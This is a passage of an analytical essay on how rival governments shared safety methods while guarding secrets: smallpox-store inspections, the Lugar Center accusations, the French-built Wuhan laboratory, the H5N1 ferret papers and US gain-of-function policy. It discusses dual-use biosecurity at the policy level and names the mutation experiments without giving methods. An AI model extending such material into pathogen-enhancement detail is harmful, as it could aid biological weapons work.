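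WHO (2018) is the published account of the 2017 inspection in Atlanta. The team covered 16 subjects, including risk assessment, the virus inventory, staff training, protective suits, emergency plans, decontamination, transport and security. It examined logbooks and floor plans and spent a full day in the laboratory and its supporting areas. Two inspectors entered the vault where the CDC stores the virus. The team graded each problem from 1 (improvement advisable) to 3 (immediate action required).

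The inspectors found no problems of the most serious kind. The problems they did find were mostly mundane, such as training records that lacked the trainer's signature. They had no concerns about security, and the published section on it is only two paragraphs long.

WHO schedules inspections for the annual maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that inspectors can reach areas that are hard to enter when the virus is in use. But this means they do not see anyone handle the virus. In Atlanta, they partly made up for this by choosing archived security footage of a transfer and checking it against the written procedure.

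Two representatives of Vector observed the Atlanta inspection but could not attend the inspectors' private discussions or the presentation of results. WHO says this arrangement spreads good practice and keeps the inspections fair to both sides. Both laboratories agreed to the same inspection protocol and rating scale. The inspectors "requested further work on some issues" at Vector in 2016 and used almost the same words about Atlanta the next year.

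WHO reported that the latest inspection, in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026, again found nothing that needed immediate correction, and it asked the CDC for a plan to address smaller points. WHO has also published its report on the Vector inspection of 3 to 8 November 2025. Publication can be slow; WHO lists the report on the May 2022 visit to Atlanta under a 2024 reference number.

Such an inspection is much easier to accept than a search for a weapons program, because the inspectors check whether staff store and handle a declared virus safely and do not have to judge the purpose of the research. A separate WHO committee oversees all work with the live virus. Both countries also have something to lose by refusing, because the WHO assembly decides whether to keep the stocks. It endorsed keeping them in 2024 and plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee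 on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. But the inspections cover only the two official stores, so they cannot show whether anyone has hidden smallpox elsewhere, including in Russia's closed military institutes.

### Accusations against American-supported laboratories

The United States also helped other former Soviet states build safer laboratories. The best known is the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, Georgia, named after the senator who co-founded the Nunn–Lugar program. OC Media traces the center to American–Georgian agreements of 1997 and 2002 on preventing the spread of biological weapons technology and pathogens. The center opened in 2013. It diagnoses diseases and keeps Georgia's dangerous pathogens in one secure place.

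Russia's Foreign Ministry complained about the center in April 2017 (Civil.ge). On 4 October 2018 General Igor Kirillov, commander of Russia's biological defense troops, claimed that secret American weapons tests there had killed at least 73 people (Wright and Pandey, 2018, *Russia claims US tested bioweapons in Georgia*). He also accused the United States of building up its military biological potential "under the guise of peaceful research" at laboratories in Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan (Aliyev, 2018). The practice he alleged closely matches what the Soviet Union had done with Biopreparat.

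A Pentagon spokesman denied the claims and told the German broadcaster DW that Russia was trying to divert attention from its own behavior. Georgia had already invited the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention in July to visit the center. Nineteen representatives of 17 countries, including the United States, visited on 14 and 15 November 2018. Russia declined to take part, according to the American embassy's statement in The Messenger, a Georgian newspaper.

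Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, was an independent member of the visiting team. In *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (2018), she explains that visitors could inspect rooms, ask to see documents and interview staff, but could not take photographs. Four experts with suitable training entered the high-containment laboratory. Staff could limit access case by case if they explained why and offered an alternative, much as in the Russian visits of the 1990s. The organizers said the visit was not a substitute for verification and that the team would not formally judge whether Georgia was complying.

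The visit therefore could not prove that the accusations were false, but Russia's refusal to send an expert counts against them, because a government that believed a nearby laboratory was killing people had good reason to send one. But Georgia made the visit easier to dismiss as publicity by inviting journalists to the opening session, where a deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda".

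The center also had features that a suspicious government could point to. Nine American military personnel worked there for a tenant, a US Army research institute. The building contained more high-containment space than the center used, partly because some of it had failed certification. In 1992 the Americans, British and Russians had agreed to look for such excess capacity as a possible sign of a weapons program, according to the text republished by FAS. The innocent explanation is plausible, but an outsider would have to rely on the staff's word for it.

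If the American funding had been civilian and there had been no military tenant, the accusation might have been less convincing to outsiders, though this probably would not have satisfied Moscow. The head of Georgia's disease control agency told Agenda.ge that Russia was really worried because Georgia no longer depended on it and was looking to the West. Georgia's Foreign Ministry later refused a separate Russian visit, citing Moscow's "aggressive disinformation campaign", but said it was open to another visit by members of the Convention.

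After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made similar accusations about laboratories there and raised them at a formal meeting of the Convention's members that September. In a reply published by the United Nations (2022), another government argued that such cooperation helps countries detect outbreaks and improves biosafety. The members reached no consensus on whether the accusations had merit, and in October Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). A year later, with the war still under way, WHO inspectors returned to Vector.

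## Biosafety rules, the Wuhan laboratory and the H5N1 papers

The WHO inspectors who visit the two smallpox stores check safety practices that any laboratory can look up. These practices, called containment, are the equipment, building design and habits that keep a microbe inside the laboratory. Governments have little reason to hide them, because a virus that escapes in one country can reach others, and a description of an air filter does not explain how to make a weapon. Sharing was harder when France helped China build a laboratory in Wuhan for the deadliest viruses, and harder still when American advisers asked two journals to leave out parts of papers on bird flu.

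### Public manuals

WHO published its first biosafety manual in 1983 and released the fourth edition in the winter of 2020–21, after five years of preparation. According to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the funding came from the Canadian government, the US State Department and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that also supplied equipment to the nuclear security center in Beijing. The licence lets anyone copy, adapt or translate the text for non-commercial use. The Pentagon would probably not fund a manual on warhead safety that was free to the public.

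Many countries also have their own manuals. The American one dates from 1984. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* stresses in its foreword that the manual is advice, not regulation, but acknowledges that some people use it as regulation.

The American manual describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill. Level 2 adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or spray. Level 3 is for microbes that cause serious diseases, such as tuberculosis, when inhaled, and its ventilation draws air inward to keep it from drifting into the corridor. Staff at level 4, who handle viruses such as Ebola, usually wear sealed suits with a separate air supply and take a chemical shower on the way out.

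Biosafety levels describe laboratories rather than particular microbes. As the trade magazine Lab Manager explains, a risk assessment determines the level, so the same organism can need different precautions depending on what staff do with it and how much they handle. Many people assumed they could look up a microbe and copy the matching level. To correct this, WHO built its fourth edition around risk assessment and grouped the precautions into core requirements for every laboratory, heightened control measures, and maximum containment.

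WHO's risk assessment has five steps. Suppose a hospital laboratory wants to test patients' samples for tuberculosis:

1. The staff gather information, such as how the disease spreads, how many samples will arrive and how experienced the technicians are.
2. They evaluate the risks by asking how likely each accident is and how bad it would be. Opening a tube might release droplets that a technician could inhale.
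3. They develop a strategy by deciding how much risk is acceptable and which precautions they can afford and maintain.
4. They choose the precautions and put them in place. A genetic test that does not require growing the bacteria may remove more danger than an expensive ventilation system.
5. They review the result, especially after an accident or a change of method or staff.

None of these steps requires anyone to explain how to make tuberculosis more dangerous. The manual leaves judgment to the laboratory's staff, because it cannot account for how well a particular cabinet works or how tired the technicians get. Working for hours in a sealed suit also takes tacit knowledge, which people gain through supervised practice rather than by reading a chapter.

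The strongest argument against sharing containment skills is that weapons makers need them too. Better containment at Sverdlovsk could have prevented the anthrax deaths of 1979, but it would also have protected a secret weapons program. A government that wants biological weapons can read the manuals anyway, so withholding them would mostly hurt hospitals. But a complete level 4 laboratory is much harder to get than a manual, and China asked France for one.

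### A French laboratory in Wuhan

The SARS epidemic of 2003, caused by a new coronavirus, convinced the Chinese government that it needed a level 4 laboratory. Alain Mérieux, a French industrialist with long ties to China, had supported the idea since the mid-1990s. In October 2004 France and China signed an agreement that allowed France to transfer parts and know-how for such a laboratory at the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

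France asked for guarantees in return. China promised to strengthen its laws on holding and moving dangerous microbes, drawing on French rules, and to let its virus strains be inventoried and inspected. A joint steering committee was to help choose the research, monitor it and report on it every year.

*The strange saga of how France helped build Wuhan's top-security virus lab*, by Laske and Massey of the French news site Mediapart, is the most detailed account of what followed. They report that French defense officials feared the Chinese army would copy the laboratory, and that most experts doubted France could monitor it. Many of their sources were unnamed officials speaking in 2020, when they had reason to claim they had foreseen trouble. But Bernard Kouchner, a former foreign minister who favored the project, also remembered opposition from the Defense Ministry and the foreign intelligence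 service.

One civil servant said that the Chinese side treated safety from accidents and security from malicious acts as the same thing. Chinese uses a single word for both, which may have contributed to this. The difference mattered in this case because a laboratory can have excellent air filters but poor control over who removes samples.

The French agencies also made mistakes. Around the beginning of 2010 Mérieux, who by then co-chaired the steering committee, complained that they had put the training of Chinese staff in the wrong order and had not finished reviewing China's safety documents. He warned of a serious biological accident if the laboratory opened under these conditions. A senior Foreign Ministry official largely agreed with him. Some of the civil servants he had blamed later said that they were the ones who had warned of the dangers.

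A Lyon architecture firm designed the laboratory, modeling it on the one in Lyon. A French company handled the containment systems, and a Chinese firm did most of the construction. The U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018) puts the cost at $44 million and the time at eleven years, evidently counting from the agreement, since workers laid the first stone only in 2011. Hervé Raoul, who directed the Lyon laboratory, told Science&Santé (2017), the magazine of the French medical research institute Inserm, that few people know how to design and run such a building.

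Wuhan staff also trained abroad, mostly for short periods:

| Place and date | Who went | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 2009 | Six researchers | Good practice in a level 4 laboratory, three weeks each |
| Lyon, 2015–2016 | Three people, including the vet for the future animal rooms | The same, three weeks each |
| Galveston, Texas, April–May 2016 | One person | Building management, basic operations and general containment |
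| Galveston, Texas, April 2018 | Two researchers | Two and a half days on running level 3 laboratories |

Someone also went to a laboratory in Geelong, Australia. *Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory User Training Program, China* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives the Wuhan institute's own count for Lyon as only four people. That count may be lower because it includes only those who went on to teach others.

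These people became the main instructors for a program that Wuhan set up in 2017. Trainees had to score more than 90 percent on a written test and then practice in a mock laboratory without live microbes. They then worked in the real laboratory under a mentor, who reported on whether they were ready to enter alone. This is good evidence that foreign practices reached Wuhan, although the account comes from the people who ran the program. It does not show how well staff followed the practices in their daily work.

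### Losing sight of the laboratory

China's accreditation body certified the laboratory in early 2017 without French participation. The joint steering committee had held its last meeting in June 2016. When Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve attended the opening in February 2017, France announced 1 million euros for five years of joint research involving about fifty French scientists. According to Laske and Massey, none ever took up a position there. Raoul accepted a seat on the scientific council of a research center at the Wuhan institute, but as far as he knew the council never met. He had visited the laboratory several times but had never seen it in operation.

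France could still withhold what it had not yet delivered. Its health and defense authorities refused repeated Chinese requests for virus strains from Lyon, and the head of Inserm refused further technical support because nobody could monitor its use. These refusals kept dangerous material out of a laboratory that France could no longer monitor, but they did not restore French access to it.

At some Russian nuclear sites, the Americans had planned to pay only after receiving evidence that the work was done. French officials had nothing comparable to withhold over the Wuhan building itself, and China's most important promises concerned what would happen after France had handed it over. When one civil servant asked what would happen if China did not keep its promises, managers admitted that they had nothing to bargain with.

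It is less clear who ended the cooperation. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, said China might have wanted to exclude the French, or France might have lost interest. Raoul had told the Inserm magazine in 2017 that China's national policy would determine the laboratory's final program. By then the French apparently no longer expected to help choose the research, although the 2004 agreement had promised them that role.

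### Texas and the embassy cables

*The Galveston National Lab and Wuhan Institute of Virology* (Galveston National Laboratory, 2020) dates the American partnership to 2013. The Texas laboratory, part of a state university, has trained people from more than 45 countries, so training staff from Wuhan was not unusual.

In 2020 the U.S. Department of Education demanded details from the university, whose lawyer replied with a list of visits and courses (Wernick, 2020, *UT System Supplemental Response to Department of Education*). Apart from the training in Texas, Wuhan scientists had attended one day of an online course in 2013, and their institute's leaders had come to give talks and tour the building. The American and Chinese science academies also held joint workshops on biosafety and new diseases.

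The letter also lists six postdoctoral fellows and two visiting scientists who did research at Galveston, most of them on viruses such as Zika and West Nile. Han Xia spent three years there studying the tick-borne virus that causes Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, then returned to Wuhan and was first author of the article on its training program. Years of laboratory work teach far more than a two-day course, including research skills. It would have been nearly impossible to separate the safety lessons from the virology, because a scientist learns to handle a virus safely by working with it.

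A European training network faced a similar question about its courses in high-containment laboratories. *Benefits of a European Project on Diagnostics of Highly Pathogenic Agents* acknowledges that trainees could gain deep insight into the host's capabilities and security, but answers that the partner countries had chosen people who were responsible for laboratory safety at home. This safeguard is reasonable among friendly governments, but it depends on trusting whoever chooses the trainees.

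In January 2018 the American embassy in Beijing told Washington in a cable that the Wuhan laboratory had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators". It also said that scientists there did not understand how the Chinese health authorities decided which viruses the laboratory could study. The scientists had permission to work on Ebola, for example, but not to import it. The embassy had heard that Galveston was helping to train technicians and thought this might ease the shortage over time. Judging by the university's list, the help was small. One person came for practical training in 2016, and two more came for the short course three months after the cable.

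The diplomats mainly described a need for more cooperation. They wrote that China would probably need more technical help from abroad, in a passage that the State Department at first blacked out. U.S. Right to Know's *Wuhan lab denied BSL4 access for SARS work without clear reasoning* quotes the passage. Yuan Zhiming, who had represented the Wuhan institute on its visits to Galveston, also wrote shortly before the pandemic that most Chinese laboratories lacked specialized biosafety managers.

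After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, American politicians read the same cables as evidence that the virus had leaked from the institute. CNN (2020) called those allegations unproven, and the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* noted that the cables raised no safety concern about the coronavirus research itself. Whether people caught the virus from an animal or through a laboratory accident remains unresolved, and a shortage of technicians in a new laboratory two years earlier cannot settle it.

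The dispute also exposed a badly written contract. Galveston's agreement with the Wuhan institute treated all shared documents as confidential and let either side ask the other to destroy its "secret files", according to U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that investigates the origin of the pandemic. The university admitted that the clause might conflict with state law and ended its agreements with the Chinese laboratories. It said that nobody had ever asked it to destroy anything, and that the partners had done no joint research on coronaviruses. The clause was especially damaging because most of the cooperation was ordinary safety training that needed no secrecy, yet it gave people reason to suspect a cover-up, and the university had to convince them that its files were complete.

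### Two papers on bird flu

Two flu studies caused alarm in 2011, mainly for reasons other than containment. H5N1 bird flu often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

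The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. Its members agreed that the research was important, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they feared someone could use the details to make such a virus. In December they recommended that the journals publish the main findings without those details.

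The scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a WHO meeting in February 2012, then revised their papers. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, and its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after further scientific changes.

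The board split over two questions of fact. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as the original, so his paper could directly help someone cause harm. The majority also expected health agencies to use the mutations as warning signs when testing birds and people. The minority doubted this because viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

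The minority's doubts about surveillance were reasonable, but they did not address another of the majority's worries, that other countries might become less willing to cooperate against flu if they thought the United States was withholding information that could save lives. Both sides agreed that any additional information enabling someone to build a deadly, easily spread virus would need separate consideration.

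The board also found that both teams had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions. Containment can keep a virus from escaping, but it has no effect on what people learn from the published paper. The scientists had used well-known techniques, but the board was worried about the particular combination of changes and the evidence that they worked. Even from the version with the details removed, a hostile laboratory would have learned that the experiment could succeed.

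Both papers appeared in 2012, during a pause of about a year that flu researchers had placed on experiments of this kind. CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research* reports that forty leading scientists declared the pause over in January 2013.

### Sharing the details with only some people

National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that the original plan was for journals to publish the shortened papers and for selected scientists to receive the rest. All the board's members wanted a system for sharing the omitted material, but nobody had one ready. The board called the need for one "critical" but did not say how it would work.

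The practical difficulty was that many people could claim a good reason to see the details. H5N1 was infecting poultry in many countries, whose veterinary and public health laboratories might all want to look for the mutations. Sharing the details widely enough to improve surveillance would have made a leak likely, while a short list of recipients would have excluded some of the countries most at risk, which had also been supplying virus samples to the rest of the world.

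The board also mentioned legal questions, some of which are easy to see. The board could only give advice, and the work was unclassified, with nothing like Restricted Data to cover it. One team was in the Netherlands, so American classification could not have covered all the copies. A government trying to control the full papers would have needed agreements with the other countries involved, and none existed.

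The American and Russian weapons laboratories had managed something similar in the 1990s with their category of sensitive but unclassified information. But unlike flu research, that exchange involved only two governments, had known recipients, and had a joint committee that approved each subject.

The designers of warhead inspection equipment could avoid revealing secrets because an inspector could do her job with only a green or red light. In principle, a trusted laboratory could have done something similar with the flu mutations, keeping the list secret and telling others whether a sample contained them. But every country would have had to rely on that laboratory, and anyone allowed to submit enough altered sequences could have worked out the list. A health agency that wanted to search its own samples would have needed the same details that made the papers dangerous.

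### From voluntary principles to funding bans

The United States adopted its first general policy on dual-use research in the life sciences in the same week as the board's final vote. The policy required agencies to review the risks of federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. This let funders ask scientists to change a risky experiment before they did it. By the time the H5N1 papers reached the journals, the only decision left was how much to print.

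In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten voluntary principles meant to help institutions write their own codes of conduct for scientists. The principles cover topics including training, managing risks during research and weighing possible harm before publishing. American and Chinese experts could agree on them without revealing sensitive findings, but they are too general for an editor to use in deciding which part of a flu paper to cut.

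Another safeguard is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A scientist who wants to build a microbe from a published genetic sequence may order the DNA from a specialist company. The company can check the order against known dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity before shipping. Screening makes a published sequence harder to misuse without requiring that it be kept secret, though a determined buyer will look for a supplier that does not screen. A 2024 American framework set requirements for federally funded researchers who buy synthetic genetic material. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it.

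The order dealt mainly with gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, as the ferret experiments had done. It came one day before a stricter 2024 policy on dual-use research was due to take effect. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign institutions in "countries of concern", such as China. Trump presented the order partly as a response to the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* described that theory as unsupported.

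Reason (2025) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stopped considering new grants for dangerous gain-of-function work two days after the order. In June it announced that it would suspend existing ones. The White House had given its officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. A new independent body must review projects that might turn into such research. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that officials now judge a project mainly by its possible consequences and no longer by whether the microbe is on a short list. Institutions that break the rules can lose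 federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The restriction on countries of concern is broader than the ban on dangerous experiments. It covers all federally funded life sciences research there, however harmless, and work by listed institutions or individuals in other foreign countries. The restriction counts building level 3 and level 4 laboratories as research, so the United States could not fund a project like the Wuhan laboratory in a listed country. A safety course in Texas for visiting technicians would probably still be possible, since it would be in the United States and would not be research.

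The French experience supports the case for a ban, because a government should be wary of paying for work it cannot monitor. But cutting all research ties also removes a source of information. American diplomats learned about the shortage of technicians in Wuhan from people at the laboratory, while the two countries' scientists were working together. The ban is easier to defend for dangerous experiments than for research on disease surveillance or laboratory safety.

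The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work unless it involves a listed country, institution or person. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects outright, but its rules apply once a funded researcher plans to make a dangerous microbe that a computer has designed.

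The rules on publication have changed little since the H5N1 dispute. Journals "could consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly, and researchers may have to warn publishers before submitting one. The policy does not set up a system for sending a paper's full details to a limited group of scientists.

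## How the exchanges kept secrets apart, and how well it worked

The advisers who reviewed the bird flu papers wanted only some readers to have the dangerous details, but had no system for arranging this. Governments that shared safety methods with rivals faced much the same problem, and between them they found seven partial solutions.

### Seven ways of holding back

Most exchanges combined two or three of these:

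1. Share the idea but no design. The United States let the Soviet Union know that a warhead could carry a coded lock and left Soviet engineers to build their own. This only helps a recipient that can do the rest of the work.
2. Protect the material and leave the weapon alone. This covers fences, seals and scales, though the people who install them may still learn where the plutonium is.
3. Use civilian sites and partners. Trainees at the Beijing center practice in a mock plant with nothing secret in it, but the military stocks stay out of reach.
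4. Comment without volunteering. An expert can answer a narrow question, or test a device the other side has built, without describing his own weapons, as the Russian team leader did when Sandia asked about plutonium cores. This depends on one person's judgment in the middle of a conversation.
5. Show a yes or no in place of data. An information barrier does this with red and green lights, and the inspector has to trust the box.
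6. Have officials review topics and people. They can approve a subject and a guest list, but they can't control what someone says over dinner.
7. Let an international body inspect. Neither Washington nor Moscow has to rely on the other's inspectors at the smallpox stores, because the WHO sends its own. Both governments first had to declare the stores.

| Case | Means used | What stayed closed | What ended it |
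|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead locks, Soviet Union | Idea but no design | How the locks worked | Nothing to end, since the disclosure was public |
| American and Russian laboratories | Material, not weapons; comment without volunteering; review of topics | Warhead designs and many buildings at the Russian weapons laboratories | Warhead safety: disputes over liability and secrecy, 2005. Most material security: the break over Ukraine, 2014 |
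| Warhead inspection equipment | Yes or no in place of data | The measurements | Loss of political support, 2002, though research continues |
| American and Chinese laboratories | Material, not weapons; review of topics and people | Warhead safety and most basic physics | Spying accusations, 1999 |
| Beijing nuclear security center | Civilian sites and partners | China's military stocks | Still open, though official talks stopped after 2018 |
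| Former Soviet biological institutes | Review of projects and people | Russia's military institutes | Visits faded by 1996; doubts about Russian compliance hampered aid from 2002 |
| Smallpox stores | International inspection | Sensitive details in the published reports | Still running |
| Wuhan laboratory | Joint review of research; France withheld virus strains | The working laboratory, to the French | Faded after the joint committee last met in 2016 |

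In four of these cases, the part closed to outsiders was also the most worrying: the Russian weapons laboratories, China's military stocks, Russia's military biology institutes and the working laboratory in Wuhan. Protecting secrets often kept outsiders away from the hazard too.

### Documented leaks and alleged ones

Most of the public evidence about leaks concerns China and the American weapons laboratories, because Congress and the White House demanded investigations in the late 1990s. No government appears to have published a comparable study of the exchanges with Russia or of the biological programs.

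In the main official study, which Admiral Jeremiah's panel reviewed, intelligence analysts and weapons designers searched China's nuclear program for places where American information had played a part, according to CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999). Their leader told them to keep separate what they knew, did not know, could not know, judged from evidence and speculated from experience. They still could not distinguish what China had gained through scientific contacts from what it had gained through espionage, so the study does not establish whether the exchanges gave away weapons secrets.

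Individual cases say more. CRS's *China*, a report that the Congressional Research Service (CRS) last updated in 2006, describes the public ones. The main ones appear here beside the charge against the exchange program itself:

| Incident | What is established | Link to an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lee's disclosure to Chinese nuclear scientists, 1985 | He admitted it in a plea bargain | Scientific contact, a decade before the formal program |
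| Lee's talk on tracking submarines, 1997 | He admitted that he had not reported his lectures in China | Took place while the program was running; no known link |
| Loss of W-88 warhead information, possibly 1984–1988 | China had the information, but nobody has proved who supplied it | None known |
| Loss of neutron bomb data from Livermore, around 1980 | The laboratory's suspect lost his job, but prosecutors never charged him | None known |
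| Weapons academy managers using visits to gather intelligence | The Cox committee alleged it without giving an example of a lost secret | Direct |

Lee's case is the best documented leak through scientific contact. In China in January 1985, he described classified work he had done at Los Alamos on using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. His lawyer said he had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his reputation in China. He escaped an espionage charge partly because the Energy Department had declassified the laser information in 1993. He was sentenced to a year in a halfway house. By 1997 he was working on radar for a private company, and he gave the submarine talk at the Beijing institute that models warheads for China's weapons academy.

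Lee carried the information abroad in his head, so a fence around an American laboratory would not have stopped him. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Working Group on Foreign Visits and Assignments* (1999) found no known case of a foreign visitor committing espionage at the Energy Department's laboratories, while employees with security clearances had compromised secrets. But a visitor who learns too much by asking a friendly question has not necessarily committed espionage. The Rudman panel, as quoted by CRS, said Chinese intelligence had become very proficient at "seemingly innocuous elicitations of information".

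### How good the screening was

Officials reviewed visitors and topics less thoroughly than the rules required. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) found that between 1994 and 1996 the Energy Department checked the backgrounds of only about 5 percent of visitors from sensitive countries at Los Alamos and Sandia, compared with 44 percent at Livermore. Some of the unchecked visitors had suspected ties to foreign intelligence.

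The laboratories identified 72 visits in those three years that involved sensitive subjects. GAO's auditors found other visits that may have involved such subjects and took place without review, including some on inertial confinement fusion, which has uses in both energy and weapons. One laboratory sent a newsletter containing classified information to 11 foreigners. In October 1998 GAO told Congress that foreign nationals sometimes had access to classified information.

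These findings cover all foreign visitors, who made about 7,000 visits to the three laboratories in 1996. The Chinese exchange accounted for a tiny share of those visits and had its own background checks, escorts and approved topics. If these safeguards worked as its organizers described, closing the exchange probably ended one of the laboratories' better-supervised foreign contacts.

The Energy Department replied that the auditors overrated background checks. It had a point, since a check on a Chinese visitor would have done nothing about Lee. Deciding which topics were sensitive was harder. GAO blamed unclear criteria, and the advisory board later warned that an ill-defined category of "sensitive" technology would confuse people and that laboratories would enforce it unevenly. The board wanted the department to classify a dangerous project or rely on existing export rules. The American–Russian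 warhead safety agreement had made a middle category work, but under that agreement each government marked its own sensitive information, so the recipient did not have to guess.

Some secrets were exposed without any exchange. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), whose special panel Rudman led, reported that in the Energy Department's early days, classified documents on the most advanced American warheads had turned up on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos.

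### What outsiders cannot know

A country that has learned a secret has little reason to announce it, but the Cox committee concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant who revealed the W-88 loss. CRS lists several possible motives, including making China's deterrent look stronger and setting off a disruptive spy hunt in the United States. If the committee was right, China chose to reveal the best evidence of a leak.

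The CIA refused to give GAO its data on visitors' backgrounds, and the FBI would not discuss possible espionage at the laboratories. Counterintelligence officials did brief GAO on recent cases of possible theft in which foreigners at the laboratories had "played a prominent role". The details stayed secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether these cases contradict the advisory board's finding two years later or were never substantiated.

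The Cox committee's former deputy staff director defended its report by saying that nearly all the important findings rested on classified information. That may be true, but it means the public has to take those findings on trust. According to the Congressional Research Service, the report admitted that the effect of the losses on China's weapons work was hard to assess "because so much is unknown".

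More is public about what the Americans learned at Lop Nur and from conversations about Chinese warheads. Hecker says his 1994 trip gave insight into the Chinese weapons establishment "far beyond anything the U.S. had ever been given". On the public evidence, the Chinese had at least as much reason to worry about these contacts as the Americans did.

The inspection equipment is easier to judge, because its designers specified exactly what information it could release. No public account describes a leak from it. But its safeguards have hardly been challenged, since the Americans ran the equipment themselves in the only demonstration on an actual weapon part.

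### Benefits, and how anyone measured them

Nobody can count the thefts and accidents an exchange prevented, so the programs in Russia counted buildings and tons of material instead. The biological programs counted scientists on the payroll, and the Wuhan institute counted people trained. The WHO comes closer to measuring safety itself, because its inspectors grade faults at both smallpox stores on the same scale and return to check whether staff have fixed them.

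What would have happened without help is clearest in Russia, where much of the improvement would probably have come late or not at all.

The case is weaker for China. Hecker expected the kind of turmoil he had seen in Russia but instead found facilities held back by years of isolation and lack of expertise. China might have overcome these problems on its own, though more slowly, and he says its work with the IAEA also played an essential role. His evidence for improvement includes a dramatic change in lax practices at a civilian institute, which he observed over some 40 visits in thirty years. He could not make the same comparison at the weapons sites.

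The talks that followed are even harder to assess. Hecker cites Brad Roberts's 2020 review of semi-official nuclear dialogues with China, published by a center at Livermore. Roberts concluded that the dialogues had helped each side understand the other's doctrine, vocabulary and fears but had not produced lasting changes in policy.

In Hecker's account, a Los Alamos proposal of August 2004 comes closest to weighing costs and benefits. It listed the likely benefits, the risks and ways to reduce those risks for each field of cooperation with China. It came from people who wanted the cooperation to resume, so it was hardly an independent judgment.

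### Differences between the cases

The harm a careless remark can do depends on what the listener already knows, so Chinese designers stood to gain more from one than Russian designers did. The CIA said that stolen information had let China concentrate on promising warhead designs and avoid less promising ones, and a hint could have the same effect. The first of the seven methods is limited for the same reason. Sharing the idea of a lock was fairly safe because a lock is not a weapon, but with the altered flu viruses, the news that the experiment could succeed was part of the danger.

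A country that receives information may also pass it to others. The CIA did not know whether China had done this with American information, but suggested that China might be less worried about sharing its older technology after obtaining newer technology.

Who holds the secret also matters. A government can open its own test site to a rival, but it does not own a drug company's secrets or control every copy of a paper on flu.

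Physical hazards are easier than information to guard without discussing how a weapon works. A clerk can count containers of plutonium, but a thief can grow germs from a stolen trace, and anyone can copy a genetic sequence without anything going missing. Guards and seals therefore work less well for germs than for plutonium, and least well for genetic sequences, so exchanges about germs or sequences have to rely more on choosing the right people and subjects.

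The exchanges also took years to develop. The Americans and Russians signed their warhead safety agreement six years after the joint explosions of 1988 and held their workshop on dismantling warheads almost six years after that. The formal program with China lasted about four years, although some of the scientists had known each other much longer. A New York Times story in March 1999 helped end it within weeks. The newspaper later admitted that "we fell short of our standards" in its coverage, as Hecker notes, but by then the laboratories were no longer in contact.

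### What ended the programs

On the public record, no program ended because of a proven leak of weapons secrets. Sudden political shocks, the usual alternative explanation, clearly account for only two of the endings.

An accusation of espionage damaged the Chinese laboratory exchange, but Congress had already ruled out cooperation on the most sensitive subject. According to CRS, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1997 barred the Energy Department from spending money on nuclear weapons cooperation with China, including work on safety and on preventing unauthorized use. Another act, for fiscal year 1999, made a ban permanent. Hecker hoped to move from guarding plutonium to warhead safety, but he faced a legal obstacle before the Cox committee existed.

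The other is American help with nuclear material in Russia. Most of that help ended after Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and no leak was involved.

The remaining endings were slower and owed more to disputes over terms, Russian concealment and fading interest.

Some exchanges continued after political shocks. WHO inspectors visited the Russian smallpox store in December 2014, the same month that Moscow ended nearly all its nuclear security work with the Americans. The inspections had a sponsor other than Washington. The Beijing center, which China runs, also outlasted the official talks.

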